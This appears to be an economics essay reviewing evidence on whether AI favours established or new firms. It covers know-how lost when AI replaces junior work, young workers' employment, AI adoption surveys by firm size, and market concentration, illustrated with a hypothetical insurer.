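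In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plans in advance. Their main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months, with revenue as a secondary outcome. Survival will be a better indicator of lasting advantage than ten weeks of sales.

Both groups had the same models and technical training, but their results differed. This supports the objection to step 2 that some firms get far more out of the same model than others. However, the knowledge that made the difference was neither secret nor hard to put into words. A teacher could explain it in weekly one-hour workshops, so any advantage it brings should shrink as more firms hear about it.

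The established insurer could send its managers to the same workshops. They would probably find it harder to act on what they learnt, since they would have to change the jobs of people already handling thousands of claims. The experiment can't show how much harder, because it included no old firms.

*AI-Native Firms*, another INSEAD study, suggests how much a new firm can gain from AI when it has no existing organisation to rearrange. American start-ups built around AI had 25% fewer staff than other start-ups of the same age and industry, but investors valued them about equally, so they were worth about a third more per employee. Investors were enthusiastic about anything to do with AI in those years, so the valuations may reflect their hopes as much as the firms' productivity.

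In Buteau's account of the experiment, the extra tasks that start-ups completed were internal, such as building products and financial models. The workshops did not increase the number of tasks that involved outsiders, such as talking to potential customers or investors. The start-up insurer could therefore expect to redesign its claims process much faster than the established insurer, but it would still have to wait for the courts before it knew whether the new process made better decisions about injury claims.

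## How firms lose know-how when AI does the junior work

The established insurer can easily save money by giving AI the work of its junior handlers, who draft letters and summarise files for the seniors. But a junior who summarises a file also hears what the senior makes of it. Today's senior handlers learned much of their judgement that way, and the insurer will need to replace them when they retire.

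### What aircraft makers and bomb designers forgot

Firms lost know-how long before AI. The economist Lanier Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. The hours of labour per aircraft fell as Lockheed built more, but rose again after it cut production in the 1970s. Learning alone can't explain that rise, because the total number of aircraft Lockheed had built never fell. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its production experience each month, so about 61% would remain after a year without production.

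Forgetting shrinks an older firm's lead just as obsolescence does. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, a factory working at a steady pace never has more than 25 months' worth of experience, and a newcomer working at the same pace would reach 86% of that maximum after four years.

Lockheed may have forgotten less than this. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes a study of costs before and after strikes at the makers of the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal, even though the assembly workers had lost practice while supervisors and managers filled in for them. Other disruptions during a slump may therefore explain part of what looks like forgetting. But a strike is a mild test because the same workers come back. An insurer that automates junior work keeps its experienced people in practice but has nobody to replace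 them when they leave.

A firm that gives its junior work to AI can lose know-how in the same way as a nuclear weapons laboratory that stops designing weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design stops and no new generation learns from the old designers, nuclear weapons will in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the design process, even though the physics is published.

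MacKenzie and Spinardi relied partly on the recollections of designers, who may like to think of their skills as irreplaceable. But the history of the first atomic bomb supports the designers' accounts. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

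### How novices pay for their training

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, shows in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that know-how can decline even when every firm makes sensible decisions. In the 2026 version of his model, people work first as novices and then as experts. Each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks. A novice who works beside an expert acquires the expert's skill and later passes it on to new novices.

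Novices have no savings, and they can't borrow to pay for training because a lender can't repossess a person's judgement. Instead, they accept low wages in exchange for training. They want to learn from the best experts so much that they will work for them for nothing, which in real firms means long hours for low pay.

Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts, and each expert who takes on work needs four novices. The best 25 experts then train all 100 novices. If AI does half the junior work, each expert needs only two novices, so the next 25 experts start taking them on too. All 100 novices still have jobs, but half now learn from experts who weren't previously good enough to take on novices. Fewer of the next generation have the best experts' skill, and the loss grows as they train novices themselves.

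Output rises at first, because more experts can produce and machines do the routine tasks better. Under Ide's formula and illustrative numbers, output is 68% higher when AI arrives. Three periods later it is about what it would have been without AI, and after four it is 16% lower. A period lasts about ten years, judging by his discount rate.

Experts may automate too much because novices can offer them only free work in exchange for training. Suppose a year beside the insurer's best claims handler would raise a novice's later earnings by £60,000, and his free work that year would be worth £25,000 to her. If AI's work is worth £30,000 to her after costs, she gains £5,000 by choosing AI, while the novice loses £60,000 in later earnings. He would gladly pay her the £5,000 difference if he could borrow it.

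The September 2025 version of the paper estimated the effect on the American economy:

$$\Delta g = 100\,(1+g)\left[1-\left(1-a\,x^{1/\theta}\right)^{\theta/T}\right]$$

Here Δ*g* is the fall in yearly growth of output per person, in percentage points, and *g* is growth before automation. The share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over is *a*, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. *θ* measures how widely experts' skill varies, and *T* is the number of years people spend at each career stage. Ide set *g* at 2%, *x* at 65%, *θ* at 0.5 and *T* at 20.

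Growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points a year if AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, and by 0.35 points if it takes over 30%. If AI also brings a one-off 7% productivity gain, as in another forecast, the larger loss would cancel that gain within 20 years and leave output about 14% lower by 2100.

Ide described these as rough calculations, not a forecast, and his 2026 revision leaves them out of its main text. They exclude any help AI gives to innovation and are very sensitive to *x*, which nobody can observe directly. If half as much growth came from passing on tacit knowledge, the loss would fall from 0.35 points to 0.08.

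### When automation does no harm

Ide also describes several cases in which automation need not weaken training, such as when the automated work teaches juniors little or nothing. For example, copying policy numbers between two systems teaches a handler little about settling claims, so the insurer can automate that task safely.

AI may also save experts so much supervision time that they take on more cases and need at least as many novices as before. This happens only if machines need much less supervision than people and the remaining human tasks don't limit how many cases an expert can take. If a senior claims handler still has to review each junior's interview notes before deciding a claim, using AI to write letters faster won't let her take many more claims.

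New technology can also create junior work. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but created work for junior analysts, who had to clean data and audit complicated formulas. Other tools make novices more productive without replacing them, as the customer-support tool did. An expert may also teach each novice better when training two instead of four.

The insurer therefore can't judge from headcount alone whether it is renewing its know-how. If trainees spend their days checking AI's letters in a separate office, the insurer could lose know-how even if it keeps them all. It could also halve their number without harm if the rest sat in on every difficult settlement.

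### When an apprenticeship is still worth it

In Ide's model, experts choose between novices and machines for today's work. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo ask whether a whole career of training still pays the firm that provides it. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says AI raises both a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the level a trainee has to reach before she adds anything to what AI does alone, and the ceiling is what she can produce once fully trained.

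In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simple calculation shows where *e* can come from. Suppose a trainee can leave at any time and earn the full value of what she knows elsewhere. The firm has to teach her slowly enough to keep some knowledge back as a reason to stay, but fast enough that she doesn't give up waiting. If she starts at output *f* and finishes at *c*, and the interest rate is *r*, the firm's gain is

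$$\frac{f}{r}\,\ln\frac{c}{f}$$

She produces little for years if *f* is low, but soon finishes training and stops working for low pay if it is high. The firm gains most when *f* is *c*/*e*, so it would like to start her at about 37% of a trained handler's output. If AI alone can produce more than that, she has to start at a higher output and finish training sooner. The table uses an interest rate of 10% and counts output above a basic wage.

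| Trained handler's yearly output | Output a trainee must exceed to beat AI | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain before training costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | No AI | – | 10 | £368,000 |
| £100,000 | £60,000 | 1.67 | 5.1 | £306,000 |
| £100,000 | £80,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 | £179,000 |
| £220,000 | £80,000 | 2.75 | 10 | £809,000 |

Training still has value when the ratio is below *e*. In the second row, the firm still gets 83% of its earlier gain. In the third, it would stop training if training cost more than £179,000 per person. In the last row, AI is as capable as in the third, but it also makes trained handlers more than twice as productive, and training pays better than in any other row.

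The insurer has to guess what the ratio will be when a trainee finishes. AI agents have improved so quickly at freelance projects that, even if their skill looks low today, it could exceed a trainee's before she is halfway through, so an insurer that stops training might be making a reasonable bet.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. There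 is no such gap among experienced workers.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, used a different method and reported a 13% decline. By the new method, the gap was 15% then, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

Employment of young people has fallen mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same economists, adds that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers rose in those that depend on tacit knowledge. This is consistent with AI replacing textbook knowledge more easily than experience.

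Other studies have similar findings. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. He also cites Atkinson and Yamco's 2026 finding that young workers' share of employment had fallen in AI-exposed sectors. Separate research that year from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, where Atkinson and Yamco work, found that pay was rising in exposed occupations that reward experience highly. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find little change in base pay so far, so the evidence on pay is less settled than the evidence on hiring.

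One rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and made firms cautious about hiring. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for how strongly higher rates affect each occupation. Another is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected. But the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Exposed young workers had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall went beyond a correction.

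Education is a harder problem because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the education an occupation requires. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it can supply the knowledge they gained at university. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring also show a gap, but they now depend more on the choice of method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

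Studies elsewhere have found mixed results. Ide mentions one from Denmark that found little measurable effect on earnings, and one from Brazil that found AI displaced young office workers but helped young production workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, which has a weakness because firms already planning to cut junior jobs may be keener to adopt AI.

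None of these studies measured know-how. If a profession took in 19% fewer people each year from now on and careers lasted thirty years, after ten years it would have only about 6% fewer people than otherwise. A firm that stopped hiring juniors altogether would have a third fewer over the same period. The ADP sample contains few firms with under ten employees and over-represents large ones, so its findings mostly describe the kind of firm that is supposed to have the most know-how to pass on.

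### Whether AI can teach the juniors

AI might also replace some of the teaching it takes away, as the customer-support tool did for new agents. But that tool learned from experienced agents. A firm that runs out of them can keep teaching the old lessons, though it needs someone to notice when those lessons no longer apply.

The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff* describes a randomised experiment with Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggests guiding questions to human tutors. Students whose tutors used it were more likely to master the topic, with the largest gains among students of poorly rated tutors. Tutors using it also gave away the answer less often. The blog contrasts this with AI that does more of the student's work, where good results during practice don't prove that the student has learned anything. A tutor can check the answer to a school exercise at once, but a trainee learning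 when to settle an injury claim may wait years to find out whether her decision was right.

In the 2025 version of his model, Ide found that an AI adviser can partly make up for poor early training, but can also reduce novices' reasons to learn. A junior handler who expects to have an AI adviser throughout her career may see no point in studying old files in the evenings.

AI makes mistakes, so firms need people who can catch them. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* discusses an experiment in which management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI than without it on a task the model could not solve. They lacked the expertise to spot the errors in its confident answers. Models in 2026 make fewer such errors, but this gives juniors less practice at catching them.

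Rousse and Scapini propose an apprenticeship that includes AI but keeps human mentors in charge. At the insurer, a trainee might decide each claim before seeing the AI's advice, then discuss any disagreement with it with a senior colleague. This would take up senior staff's time, which the insurer was probably hoping to save.

### Living off old know-how

Suppose the established insurer has 100 experienced dispute handlers. Each year four retire, and four trainees finish five years of training and replace them. Each trainee costs £30,000 a year more than AI doing the same work. Each experienced handler earns the insurer £50,000 a year more than AI alone would. The insurer then stops taking on trainees but lets its current ones finish.

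| Year | Trainees | Experienced handlers | Change in yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | +£120,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | +£600,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 88 | £0 |
| 12 | 0 | 72 | −£800,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | −£2.4 million |

Profit is higher for seven years, and the cumulative gain doesn't disappear until year 13. The insurer loses no experienced handlers in the first five years, so its managers could present the change as a pure success for AI. If they restart training in year 8, the first new handlers are ready in year 13, when only 72 of the original handlers are left. Taking on four a year would only keep the number at 72.

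The insurer's size may also protect it less than it used to. In *Learning‐by‐Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010) showed that firms may price aggressively when they both learn from production and forget. A sale at a low price can then be worthwhile because it keeps the firm in practice. But if AI handles the claims, another 10,000 policies give the insurer's staff no extra practice. The policies only add to the records, which help the AI more than the people who have to correct it.

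The table assumes that the insurer keeps the people it trains. Training one person costs £150,000 over five years, and her judgement is then worth £1.25 million over a 25-year career. If the insurer has to match a rival's offer of an extra £45,000 a year, it keeps only £125,000 of that value and would have been better off not training her. The industry would still have gained eight times the cost of her training.

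The economist Gary Becker pointed out long before AI that a firm that trains its workers may lose the benefit to a competitor. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that firms could train juniors anyway because the juniors' work covered the cost. An American law firm could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for the training upfront, without knowing whether the lawyer will stay. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company where young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code but were also more likely to leave for better jobs.

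Becker's argument applies less to know-how that is useful only in one firm. No rival will pay extra for a handler's knowledge of which of her own colleagues to trust, so the insurer can teach her that with little risk of losing the investment. The risk is greater with general judgement about settlements, because rivals will pay for it too. Firms could share the cost of teaching it, and governments can pay part. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs for certified training. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after training, though young trainees might reasonably hesitate to agree.

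If the established insurers all stop training, the start-up could suffer before they do. It has few experts of its own and was counting on hiring theirs, who would become scarcer and more expensive every year. The established insurers could then stay ahead for a decade or more, even as their own know-how shrank, because nobody else was producing any. The start-up might find it easier to recruit able graduates, and Ide cites press reports that more of them are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. But the start-up would have fewer experienced people to teach them than the established insurers that turned them away.

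## What the data show about large and small firms so far

Large American firms use AI more than small ones. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used AI in the previous fortnight, and in the winter of 2025–26 it added detailed questions about what they used it for. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

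Of the firms with AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions covered by the extra questions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. An insurer that uses AI only to write advertisements, for example, has not yet tested whether AI can do what its claims handlers do. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those asked, and firms interested in AI may have been more willing to reply.

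AI use has grown since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the Census figure for all businesses at 24.6% by early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys for each firm size.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
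| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use barely varies with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees, though the smallest firms were late to increase their use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and found that less than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used AI, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. In both countries, large firms are about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as the smallest ones.

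### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys give very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a household survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI, and 54% at firms that used language models.

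Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of the workforce. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. The October figures in the table give an adoption rate of about 23% if each firm counts once, and about 34% if firms are weighted by employment. In the winter survey, weighting by employment raised Bonney and colleagues' figure from 18% to 32%.

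The wording of survey questions also affects the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and after that whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". According to Willison, about 12% of the largest firms answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. The new question probably accounts for most of the increase. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, perhaps because a factory is more likely to use AI in its office than on its production line. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order, so later figures may not be comparable either.

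A large firm is also more likely to report using AI because it has more teams that might use it. An insurer with 10,000 staff counts as a user if one marketing team uses AI, just like a start-up where all thirty employees use it all day. Allen therefore thinks adoption rates alone can't show whether AI is helping the largest firms most or helping smaller ones compete.

Job adverts exaggerate the gap in AI adoption between large and small firms. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a recruitment website, counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its adverts mentions AI. By that measure, half of the 1% of firms that posted the most adverts had adopted AI in 2025, compared with 1.3% of the third that posted the fewest. But a firm that posts more adverts is more likely to be counted, even if it is no keener on AI. If every advert had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with two adverts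 would have about a 2% chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with seventy would have about a 50% chance.

Payment records show a smaller gap between large and small firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index that the payments company Ramp calculates from businesses' spending. More than half of the businesses in the index were paying for AI by September 2026. Small businesses were less likely to pay for it, but adoption varied much more by industry than by size. The index leaves out free tools, which may matter more to small firms, and the businesses in Ramp's records may not be typical.

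Babina argues in her 2026 review of the evidence on AI's effects, including growth and competition, that studies can reach different conclusions because they measure AI differently. Some data cover firms that use AI, some cover firms that invent it, and some cover firms that build their own systems rather than buying them. If the start-up insurer rents Claude and hires no AI specialists, it counts as an AI user in the Census data but does not appear in data on AI jobs. The established insurer would appear in both if it hired people to build its own model. A study based on hiring may therefore overstate large firms' lead in using AI.

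Firm age also complicates the comparison. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Young firms are usually small, so their higher use raises the average for small firms. Comparing firms of the same age would probably show a wider gap between large and small firms than the raw figures do.

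### What finance chiefs expect from AI

Firms that use AI more do not necessarily gain more from it. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives around the end of 2025. They asked what AI had changed at each firm that year and what the executives expected it to change in 2026. Large firms here have at least 500 employees.

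| Change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Number of employees | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Output per worker, in the executives' judgement | +1.67% | +2.10% | +2.97% | +3.06% |

Baslandze and colleagues also calculated productivity growth by subtracting each firm's change in employment from its change in revenue. For 2026 this gives 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones. Finance chiefs in both groups expected almost exactly the same increase in revenue, so nearly all of the difference comes from large firms' plans to save on wages by employing fewer people, rather than from an expectation of taking customers from smaller rivals.

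In 2025 large firms reported about twice as much extra revenue from AI as small ones, but the executives expected small firms to catch up within a year. They may be overestimating AI's effects, since they thought it had raised output per worker in 2025 by about three times as much as their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the time better work takes to bring in money. They also show that this panel's forecasts of total sales have usually been accurate, but nobody can check forecasts of the sales due to AI in the same way, because no company's accounts record those sales separately.

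Other surveys found smaller effects. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% of businesses in the winter Census survey said AI had increased their employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. The answers were similar across firm sizes. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions were performing better, but this may be partly because firms that are doing well can afford more experiments.

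Large and small firms differ most clearly in how much they can spend. The median large firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $12,500. Small firms planned to spend more per employee ($357 against $258), but a system costs much the same to build whether ten people use it or ten thousand. In a smaller follow-up survey, large firms planned to put 31% of their AI budgets into developing their own systems, and small firms 24%. At the median budgets, that is about $93,000 for a large firm and $3,000 for a small one.

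The established insurer could therefore pay for a system that draws on its claims files, while the start-up might be able to afford only subscriptions. The insurer's advantage would come from its capital, even if the system then captured some of the claims handlers' know-how.

Immature technology and untrained staff seem to keep more firms from starting with AI than money does. Of the firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% thought the technology too immature and 36% had staff who weren't trained to use it, while 18% mentioned the expense and 11% a lack of data. Money and data could still affect how much a firm gains once it has invested.

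### Market concentration and new firms

Before generative AI, AI investment seemed to help the largest firms most. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured this investment from employees' CVs. They found that from 2010 to 2018 the growth associated with AI was mostly at large firms, and that industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

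Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, found the same pattern for those years using job adverts. When an industry's share of adverts asking for AI skills grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025 the difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the strong link had disappeared, though a small effect in either direction is still possible.

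One possible reason is that the technology changed. Firooz and colleagues cite research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing had favoured large firms with a lot of data. The advances behind language models made raw data easier to process, which helped smaller firms that used less AI. The pre-2023 studies are therefore a poor guide to what a rented language model will do for a start-up.

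The link between AI and markups (the ratios of firms' prices to their costs) has lasted longer. In both periods, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI adverts was associated with a 4% to 5% increase in markups. Firooz and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has not reduced large firms' profitability.

But a markup can rise while profit on each sale falls. In the earlier example, the established insurer's markup rises from 1.25 (£100/£80) to 1.29 (£45/£35) when AI does the routine work, although its profit per policy halves from £20 to £10. The figures also cover only public companies. If a private start-up took a tenth of every public insurer's customers, the leading insurer's share of public companies' sales would stay the same.

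Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from now on. In their model, a firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can use AI, so large firms start first. As AI gets cheaper, those firms expand, but smaller firms also begin to use it and win back customers. The expansion of large firms has the stronger effect at first, so concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI and then falls. The researchers take the current rate to be about 18%, which would put the American economy just past the turning point.

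That conclusion depends on the wording of the Census question. By the old wording, only about 10% of firms were using AI in late 2025, which is below the turning point, though recalibrating the model to 10% might also move the turning point. The model also keeps the number of firms that might use AI fixed, so it doesn't cover start-ups.

Allen cites a study by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas that found a jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the University of Chicago dissertation's findings on new firms and their survival. But five-year survival can't be measured until late 2027 for any firm founded since ChatGPT's release. And if most new firms stay tiny, a rise in their number may not affect the leading firms' sales.

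### Telling know-how from other advantages

If the established insurer does gain more from AI than the start-up, its handlers' judgement is only one possible reason. The insurer also has more customers, more money, forty years of claims files, licences to operate in several regions and a name that drivers trust. These advantages tend to grow with a firm's size or age, so comparing large firms with small ones, or old with young, does not separate their effects.

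Even the job-description measure of organisation capital doesn't separate records from know-how, since Babina describes that capital as knowledge embedded in a company's "systems, processes, data, and workflows".

Researchers can learn more from events that separate a firm from its people. The table shows what should happen in these events if the firm's lead comes mainly from one source.

| Main source of the lead | A claims team joins a start-up | An old small insurer competes with a young large one | A buyer keeps the business but the staff leave |
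|---|---|---|---|
| What each handler knows | Much of the lead moves with them | The old insurer handles disputes better | Disputes become more expensive |
| How colleagues work together | The lead moves only if enough of them go together | The old insurer handles disputes better | Disputes become more expensive, even with skilled replacements |
| Private records | The lead stays behind | The insurer with more useful records leads, probably the large one | Little changes until the records are out of date |
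| Capital | The lead stays behind | The large insurer leads | Little changes |
| Customers and reputation | The lead stays behind unless customers follow the team | The old insurer may be better trusted, but the large one has more customers | Sales hold up at first |
| Licences | The start-up still needs its own | Neither leads if both have them | Nothing changes while the licences remain valid |

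The cost of disputed claims is a better measure in these tests than total profit, which all the advantages affect. Suppose a disputed claim costs the established insurer £800 less than it costs the start-up, and the gap shrinks to £500 after twelve of the insurer's claims staff move to the start-up together. The £300 difference probably comes at least partly from what the team brought with them. The remaining £500 might come from the insurer's records, but also from know-how that the twelve shared with colleagues who stayed.

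The start-up might also have bought better software that month. A researcher could check by looking at claims for cracked windscreens, which need little judgement. If the cost of those claims fell too, the software is a more likely explanation than the team.

A harder problem is that teams don't leave at random. They may leave because their employer is already in trouble, in which case its results would have worsened anyway. Changes in non-compete law help with this because they let people move for reasons unrelated to their employer's performance.

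The second test could compare the family-owned insurer with sixty employees and eighty years of experience with the technology company that has just started selling motor insurance. If know-how matters most, the family firm should spend less on difficult claims in its home region, even if the technology company is cheaper at everything else. If capital matters most, the technology company should soon be cheaper at difficult claims too. A good reputation should mainly affect how many customers renew, although it could also make claimants readier to accept an offer. The test would need more than one pair of firms, because a small firm that has survived for eighty years may be unusually good, or may have stayed small because it is not especially good.

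When a buyer takes over an insurer and the staff leave, the claims files, the brand and usually the licences remain. If the insurer's lead came from the staff's know-how, its disputes should become more expensive, but a researcher might have to wait four years or more for the injury claims to reach court. The buyer may also bring in its own methods or a better AI system, which could affect those costs too, so it would help to compare the insurer with similar ones whose staff stayed after a takeover.

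All these tests measure what know-how is worth at one moment, whereas the argument for large incumbents is that AI makes it worth more. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same kind of event before and after firms adopt AI. Suppose losing an experienced claims team used to cost an insurer £2 million a year. If it costs £3 million once AI does the routine work, AI has made the team's know-how more valuable. If it costs only £500,000, AI has either captured much of that know-how or can do the work without it. The insurer's managers might welcome the lower figure because they would depend less on their staff, but a rival that could rent the same AI would also have less need of such staff.

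The surveys so far don't follow teams from one employer to another. Most firms that use AI still use it in only a few functions, often marketing or IT, so few of them could yet provide data for the second half of the comparison.
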